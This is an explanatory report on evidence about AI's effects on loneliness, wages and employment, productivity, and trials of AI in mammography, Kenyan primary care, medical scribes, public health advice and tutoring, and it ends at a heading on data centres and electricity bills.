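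Zhao and colleagues paid practical users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. This group also met more people in person. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally get from AI. Their mood and working hours did not change significantly.

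Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness remained, and the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Some of them may have overestimated how much they needed AI.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The two-week group could earn $80 for staying away from AI, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and the money may have affected how people felt. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers also accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. Judging by Collis's results, that probably excluded at least a quarter of users, including those who value AI most. The result is good evidence that everyday chatbot use can slightly displace human contact, but it can't show whether those users would be better off without AI.

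People may also misjudge whether a chatbot's help is good for them, just as the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about personal matters such as health. Afterwards 75% said they had followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the follow-up came two weeks later. Some good advice takes longer to help, since finding a new job or repairing a friendship can take months.

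Longer studies are rarer and harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and people whose lives are getting worse may turn to AI companions for comfort.

Chatbots designed to improve wellbeing may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial at several institutions in which one such app, Flourish, improved students' positive moods. The disappointing results above come from general-purpose assistants and companions, which companies train largely to please users in single conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that such short-term approval overstates how much people will like a warm, friendly chatbot after a month.

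## Jobs, pay and productivity

Many people now use chatbots at work, and some report saving more than an hour a day. But two years after ChatGPT appeared, the earnings of Danish workers who used chatbots had grown about as much as those of similar workers who did not, with any difference smaller than 2%. In the United States, total employment was holding up in late 2026, though young people were finding fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI.

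### Where a saved hour goes

Suppose a bookkeeper works eight hours a day, and AI lets them finish the usual work in seven. If they go home early on the same pay, the whole gain is free time. Official statistics may miss it, because the employer may still report eight hours.

If the bookkeeper, now working 14% faster, instead does an hour of extra work that brings in $30, the employer might raise the bookkeeper's pay by $6 (2.5%), cut prices by $9 and keep $15 as profit. Pass-through, the share that reaches workers and customers, is then $15 out of $30, or 50%.

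Competition affects who gets the gain. If rival firms have the same software, they may cut prices until most of the gain goes to customers. If other employers want to hire the bookkeeper, more of it goes into the bookkeeper's pay. The employer could also cut staff, since seven bookkeepers can now do the work of eight.

### Chatbot use and pay in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for these effects in Danish pay records. In late 2024, they worked with the national statistics office to invite 115,000 people to answer a survey about chatbots, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded. Each respondent worked in one of 11 occupations where chatbots seemed especially useful, including software development, marketing, teaching and customer support. The economists could link every respondent's answers to the office's records of monthly earnings,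 hours and occupations up to December 2024.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so comparing earnings levels would have been misleading. Humlum and Vestergaard instead compared changes in earnings, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if users' earnings grew 8% after the launch and those of similar non-users grew 6%, the estimated effect of chatbots would be 2 percentage points.

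The estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Earnings had not risen detectably even among daily users or people who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, although the estimates for single occupations were much less precise.

*Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study, reported an average time saving of 3% and ruled out effects on earnings above 1%. Those figures imply that less than a third of the productivity gain had reached workers as pay. With the newer and more cautious limit of 2%, the share could be as high as two-thirds. The study is therefore stronger evidence that pay hardly changed than that workers received only a small share of the gain.

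Users spent little of the saved time on leisure. About 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks, roughly 30% spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or time off. AI created some of these other tasks. More than a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or dealing with ethics and compliance. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had new work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of them.

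Difference-in-differences can't detect an effect that reaches users and non-users equally. If chatbots had lowered pay equally across an occupation, the estimate would still be zero. But the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% of all Danish hours and earnings, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their pay, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

The age of the data is a bigger limitation. When the records ended, the best model could handle tasks of about 40 minutes on METR's tests, compared with about a work week in November 2026. The study is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 but provides little evidence about agents.

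Chatbot users did change occupations more often. By December 2024 they had increased their hours in their newest occupation by about 4% of a full-time job, relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them into better jobs by supplying knowledge they lacked. But people often change jobs because the new one pays more, and people new to an occupation may use chatbots more because they have more to learn.

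### Large gains on tasks, small gains in pay

Experiments on particular tasks have shown large productivity gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that among customer-service agents who used an AI assistant, output rose most for novices. An assistant can give novices answers that experienced colleagues already know.

Part of the contrast with Denmark comes from how much of their working time people use AI for. A customer-service agent spends much of the day on work the assistant helps with. Even at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it, only 28% of workers used chatbots daily. Someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on writing, and becomes 30% faster at it with AI, saves only 2.3% of the week.

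Higher output also doesn't automatically raise pay, which depends heavily on what other employers would offer. If any novice could do equally well with the same software, a novice has little power to demand a raise, and experienced workers' experience may be worth less. Employers may not know about the gain, since about 41% of workers at Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used them. Humlum and Vestergaard add that some people may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their work more pleasant, and that others may overestimate the time they save, as programmers did in METR's first trial.

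Higher output per worker can also mean fewer workers. If agents resolve 25% more cases an hour and the number of cases stays the same, a call centre needs 20% fewer agents. Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2026 that US call-centre employment was 39% below the level earlier trends would have led to, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). That doesn't mean 39% of agents lost their jobs, and companies may also have moved some of the work abroad. Still, call centres are one of the few workplaces where AI's effect on employment may already be large.

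### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest warning sign in US data concerns people aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and divided them into fifths.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, at 89 young workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start. The shortfall was 15% in the first version of the study, which used data to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

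Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it as an aid. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing junior work. Base pay changed by nearly the same amount in exposed and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

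Critics have suggested other causes. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies often hire less when borrowing costs more. Some economists also blame remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, or the pandemic's disruption of schooling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, adjusting for one factor at a time.

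| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same economists, accepts that rates affect employment in general but concludes that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring poorly. But its measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

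Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap of 8 points could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. But language models are particularly good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so graduates may be the people AI affects most. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is closer to the truth.

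The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause, because exposed occupations began losing ground well before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, they gained 13 points on the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and they have since lost 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that exposed occupations were back at their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. The end of a temporary boom can therefore explain the first 13 points of the fall but not the other 17, though this doesn't show that AI caused the rest.

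National surveys show a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. It was 13.2 points in the ADP records over a comparable period. ADP has few very small firms as clients, so young people may have found work at businesses the records don't cover.

The Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workplaces encouraged chatbots. Young people's employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at those workplaces than elsewhere. The share of early-career workers fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. The largest effect compatible with Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates would explain 0.14 points of that fall, less than a quarter.

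This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. It would miss employers who stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, and it ends 18 months before the US records do. AI could easily have become more important in those months, but the 19% shortfall is too large to attribute to AI alone.

On 1 December 2026 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae reports that 11% of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of other firms. Among employers who said AI had played some part in their cuts, 47% said inexperienced staff had suffered more and 9% said the opposite. The employers in that 47% made up only 1.7% of all firms using AI. The 1.7% would not include a company that grew by hiring only experienced people, so the survey may understate how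 hard it is to find a first job.

### The US job market in late 2026

The US showed no sign of mass unemployment from AI in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, the lowest since January 2025, partly because 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Job growth had averaged 70,000 a month that year, which is slow by past standards, but with less immigration and many people retiring, the country may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

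Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026)). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the about 1.6 million people US employers lay off or discharge in a typical month.

The count could be too high or too low. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and announcements leave out jobs that employers never filled. The monthly numbers also vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

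Goldman also estimates that construction work related to data centres employs 319,000 more people than it would if the trends before 2022 had continued. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure would not show how many jobs AI has created, because the layoff count comes from individual companies' announcements, while the construction figure is an estimate for a whole group of trades over a longer period. The construction jobs also suit different people from the jobs being cut, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

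*Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports a separate Goldman estimate that using AI reduces job growth by about 25,000 a month where it replaces workers and adds about 9,000 where it helps them. The net reduction of 16,000 a month is noticeable beside average growth of 70,000, but too small to raise unemployment much by itself.

### Productivity and real pay

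Labour productivity is the value of what workers produce in an hour. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, which makes it much more erratic. Since late 2019 productivity has grown 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. An hour of work now produces about 5% more than it would have at the old pace.

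AI can't be responsible for all of that, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Productivity growth has also slowed as AI has spread, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to revised official figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). AI may have kept it from slowing further, but faster AI research has not yet sped up productivity growth across the economy.

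Workers' pay has risen more slowly than their productivity. Hourly compensation, which includes benefits and bonuses, rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter. Average hourly earnings, a narrower measure, fell 0.8% after inflation in the year to October, the seventh yearly fall in a row (econjared (2026), in *October Inflation Comes in Warm*). The fall was 0.6% for middle- and low-paid workers.

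Most of the recent fall in real earnings came from faster inflation after the war with Iran raised fuel costs, and has little to do with AI. In *A Deeper Dive into Real Wage Trends* (2026), econjared estimates that without the war, inflation would have been about 2.7% instead of 3.7% and real hourly wages would have risen slightly.

Labour's share of economic output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. When this share falls, pay is growing more slowly than the value of what workers produce. The fall is consistent with workers receiving little of the gains from AI, but it could also be because companies have more power to set prices or workers have less power to bargain. No official statistic measures what share of the gains from AI has gone to workers.

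### What building AI and using AI add to GDP

AI can raise GDP when companies spend money on data centres and chips, and when people use the finished systems to produce more. Only the second of these raises output per hour across ordinary jobs.

US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs ocenił, że zatrudnienie przy centrach danych przekroczyło trend* (2026). Spread over four years, that is about half a percentage point of GDP a year. The actual boost to GDP is smaller, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a US company buys $1 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so GDP stays the same. Construction adds more per dollar because most of the work is done in the US. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers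 cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) puts spending on data-centre construction at a record annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the year before.

Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If companies spend $300 billion one year and $500 billion in each of the next two, their spending adds to GDP growth in the second year but not in the third. Goldman expects the boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Rising AI share prices have also encouraged shareholders to spend more. Goldman estimates this effect at about 0.25% of GDP over the past year, though it could reverse if share prices fell.

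The contribution from using AI is much harder to measure. The Danish study allows a rough estimate for the chatbots of 2024. The 11 occupations it covers account for 20% of all hours worked. If everyone in them saved 3% of their time and used all of it for equally valuable work, the economy would produce about 0.6% more. If half of the saved time went into checking AI's mistakes or other work of little value, the gain would be 0.3%. Other occupations and newer models would add to this, but the gain from using AI in 2024 was probably small.

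### A low forecast and a high one

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the best-known low forecasts. Humlum and Vestergaard cite his prediction that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years, or at most about 0.7% in total. Total factor productivity growth is the part of economic growth that more workers and equipment can't explain.

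Goldman's baseline is much higher. Goldman assumes AI will eventually make workers in rich countries 15% more productive, over a transition that one of its economists expects to take ten years (IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026)). That would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, but this explains only part of the twentyfold difference.

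Official statistics are too imprecise to test Acemoglu's forecast. The US government revised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change ten times as large as the yearly effect he predicts. The Danish time savings are a more useful test. If workers turned all of the saved time into output, the chatbots of 2024 alone would have produced nearly all of Acemoglu's ten-year gain in two years. His forecast therefore looks too low, unless most of the time people think they save is either not saved at all or wasted.

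Goldman's forecast is far from coming true. If AI were adding 1.4 percentage points to the 2007–2019 growth rate, productivity would be rising by almost 3% a year, but it is rising by 2.1%. The forecast could still prove right, since only about a quarter of US business establishments use AI and Goldman expects the gains to arrive gradually.

Goldman now expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, up from its earlier forecast of 6% to 7%. Many of them would find other work. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be 125,000 people a month, 25 times the rate of AI layoffs companies have announced so far. Either most of the displacement is still to come, or much of it is happening through jobs that employers never advertise. Goldman also warns that the displacement may be uneven, because companies under pressure to cut costs in a recession could automate much faster.

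## Trials in health care and schooling

Randomised trials assign people to AI or no AI by chance, so researchers can separate the effects of AI from those of other changes at the same time, which is hard to do with records of jobs and pay. In medical trials, AI has helped radiologists detect more cancers and clinicians write better notes, but the trials have not yet shown that patients end up healthier. In schools, pupils have learned more with AI when teachers guided its use, and less when a chatbot simply gave them the answers.

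### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest of these trials, MASAI, tested AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score, then one radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the higher-risk ones. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports their outcomes over the following two years. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found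 at screening.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row can be calculated from the two below it, and it matches the 29% increase in detected cancers that Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

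The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse than standard reading, and the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI passed the test. Because that interval includes no difference, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence when it says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

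Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening or would never have caused trouble. Earlier treatment may benefit the women whose cancers would have been found later, but those whose cancers would never have caused trouble had treatment they didn't need. Lund University reports that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which makes early treatment more likely to be useful. Confirming that benefit would require counting deaths over many more years.

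The saving in labour is much clearer. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, in a specialty that is short of staff. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes its use in Germany, where radiologists had AI support in screening about 260,000 women between 2021 and 2023.

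### AI checks on clinicians in Kenya

Primary care is a broader task for language models, because a patient may arrive with almost any complaint. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow one comes with advice, and a red one requires the officer to read a warning before continuing.

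The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% and 55%.

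In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Many illnesses in primary care clear up even after a wrong diagnosis, so a large fall in errors may prevent only a few bad outcomes. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out much of the study, so a more independent test was worthwhile.

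That test came in 2026, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. They randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that didn't go away, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI.

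The direction changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients but 9% of the others. Suppose 4% of patients at a difficult clinic don't recover without AI and 3% don't with it, while at an easy clinic 1% don't recover either way. If three-quarters of the AI patients but a quarter of the others attend the difficult clinic, the overall failure rates are 2.5% with AI and 1.75% without it, even though AI didn't raise the rate at either clinic.

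The adjusted result could still be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. According to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, which is 14 times as many as took part.

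The notes did improve. A panel of doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. But the tool prompts officers to fill in gaps, so it can improve the notes more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference on more specific measures, such as correct antibiotic use and new diagnoses of high blood pressure.

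Officers also disregarded much of the advice. The panel considered 92% of the red warnings it reviewed mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and not at all in 23%. The tool might do more good if officers trusted it more, though they would then also follow more of its bad advice.

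The model cost about 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures leave out the cost of building the software and training staff, and Agweyu and colleagues did not plan the spending comparison in advance.

### Note-taking for doctors

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than those working as usual, but there was no significant change for doctors given Microsoft's DAX Copilot. A doctor who writes notes for two hours a day would save about 11 minutes with Nabla.

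A second randomised trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin, found a larger saving of 30 minutes a day and less burnout. About 800 clinicians there now use the scribe, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout*. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that a larger, non-randomised comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians found only modest time savings. One of the study's authors doubts that these savings fully explain the change in burnout. Doctors may like scribes because the tools let them look at the patient instead of the screen.

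How much patients gain depends on what doctors do with the time saved. Eleven minutes is too short for another appointment in many clinics, while 30 minutes may be enough for one or two. The Wisconsin scribe also made notes more accurate for billing, which could raise what patients or insurers pay. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* says longer studies are still needed to measure the quality, cost and experience of care.

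### How members of the public lose good advice

In screening, in Penda's clinics and in note-taking, the AI's output goes to a trained person rather than directly to the patient. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do so without a trained person's help. In 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this kind of use with 1,298 British adults for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

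Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to join a control group, who could use anything they would normally use at home and mostly chose internet search.

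The models performed well when the researchers gave them the full scenario. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each later stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model talks with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant gives a final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

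GPT-4o could have named a relevant condition for about 95 of 100 people using it, but it did so for only 66, and at most 34 people included one in their answer. So about 29 people were never told of a relevant condition that the model could have named, and at least 31 were told of one but left it out of their answer.

The first loss occurred mainly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

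The second loss occurred because the models gave people several possibilities and little help in choosing between them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Participants without a chatbot were better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did. Chatbots made no clear difference to what people decided to do. Overall, about 43% of participants chose the right course of action, while the models alone chose it 56% of the time.

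Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

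However, the participants were not ill and earned only £2.25 each. Someone in pain might describe the symptoms more fully and read the answer more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The scenarios also involved common conditions, which people may already recognise or easily find through a search engine, so a chatbot might be more useful for a rare disease.

### Do newer models close the gap?

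Newer models have more medical knowledge than those in the Oxford-led study. But GPT-4o already recognised 95% of the study's scenarios, so the extra knowledge could add little unless the newer models were also better at asking questions and explaining answers.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these skills in July 2026 with vague, misspelled messages to recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One imagined patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later mentioned diabetes, a missed insulin dose and strange breathing, which together suggest an emergency.

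In nine of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short general instruction to ask about urgent signs first reduced that number to zero. Much of the problem therefore comes from how companies set up their models. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models began the food-poisoning case by asking about long-term illness or medication, and none did without it.

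The models were much better at correcting dangerous plans, such as sleeping off the symptoms, and did so in eight of nine conversations without the instruction and all nine with it. But the patients were scripted, and real patients may skip parts of a reply or leave the chat early. The study also used only four cases, so the exact proportions mean little.

Newer models still make errors when the question is clear. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes advised less urgent care than the patient needed and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases.

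An AI designed to interview patients can probably close much of the first gap. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) reports on AMIE, a Google system that questioned 100 real patients by text before their urgent-care appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the doctors' final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and in 75% that diagnosis was among the first three. Human supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one.

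AMIE's 90% is well above the 66–73% for the models that talked with Bean's participants, though the two studies used different patients and scored the answers differently. AMIE also avoided the second gap, because a doctor interpreted the list. The AMIE study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have without AMIE. To find out whether newer models help people on their own, researchers would have to repeat the Oxford-led experiment with those models and real users.

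One in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean and colleagues cite. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. If one answer in a thousand were harmful, that would be more than 40,000 harmful answers a day. Sound advice on the same scale could help many people, especially those who can't easily see a doctor.

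### Tutoring in Nigeria, Turkey and Taiwan

Trials in schools also test whether a capable model makes its user more capable. In the most encouraging one, the World Bank tested an after-school English programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024. Pupils in their first year of senior secondary school used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, in two 90-minute sessions a week for six weeks. Teachers chose the topics, suggested prompts and kept the pupils working.

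Participants scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils whom the researchers had randomly left out of the programme, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 59th. The World Bank team equated the overall gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but that figure is high partly because pupils in such schools usually learn little in a year.

The trial's main weakness is that the other pupils had no after-school lessons. The programme provided about 18 extra hours of supervised English, and some of the gain would probably have appeared with ordinary textbooks. The result is good evidence for the package of time, teachers and AI, but it can't show how much the AI added.

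A trial in Turkey by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, separates these effects better. Nearly a thousand high-school pupils attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with their usual notes and textbooks, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutor built on the same model. They gave the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints, not answers.

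| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with usual materials | Later exam score, compared with usual materials |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Both versions looked successful on practice scores alone. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, so they did less of the thinking that practice is supposed to train. They also didn't realise they had learned less. Since both versions used GPT-4, the difference must come from the tutor's design rather than a more capable model.

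The tutor prevented the harm but did not raise exam scores. Four short sessions also don't show what happens over a school year, when pupils might learn to use a chatbot more sensibly or come to depend on it more.

A longer trial from 2026, by a team that again included Bastani, suggests how an AI tutor might do better. About 770 high-school students in Taiwan took a five-month Python programming course with the same AI tutor. For half of them, software also chose each practice problem based on their progress, while the rest worked through a fixed sequence. Students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, enough to move an average student to about the 56th percentile. Because everyone had the tutor, the trial measured the benefit of better-chosen problems, not of having an AI tutor.

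Few young people use AI under such conditions. Students who use ChatGPT to study usually have no teacher present and are free to ask for the answer. Their use is therefore closer to that of the ordinary chatbot in Turkey than to the lessons in Nigeria.

### Skills without the AI

Experienced professionals can lose skills too. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk for Kenyan clinicians and cite a 2025 study of colonoscopies, examinations in which doctors look for growths that may become cancer. Doctors at four Polish centres found such growths in about 28% of examinations done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in about 22% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. Randomised trials have found that doctors detect more growths while using AI, so the same tool could improve their results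 and weaken their own skill.

Reliance can also do harm while the AI is in use. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with the help of a language model. The researchers included some questions that the model had got wrong, and did not warn the doctors. The model's help raised accuracy overall but also led some doctors to accept its mistakes, and a tendency to agree with the AI makes human review a weaker safeguard.

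It may matter whether people attempt the work before the AI helps. In the Turkish trial, the ordinary chatbot could solve a problem before the pupil had tried it. At Penda, officers record their own findings and decisions before the AI comments. In Penda's first study, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning from the warnings, but the officers may instead have learned to write notes that trigger fewer red alerts. Comparing the same officers' unaided diagnoses before and after several months of using the tool would help settle the question.

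## What households pay, and who is left out

AI mainly benefits the people who use it, but everyone pays some of the costs. In the mid-Atlantic United States, data centres have probably added about $7 to $11 a month to many household electricity bills. Only about half of US adults use a chatbot, and people with high incomes are much more likely to use one than people with low incomes.

### How a data centre changes an electricity bill

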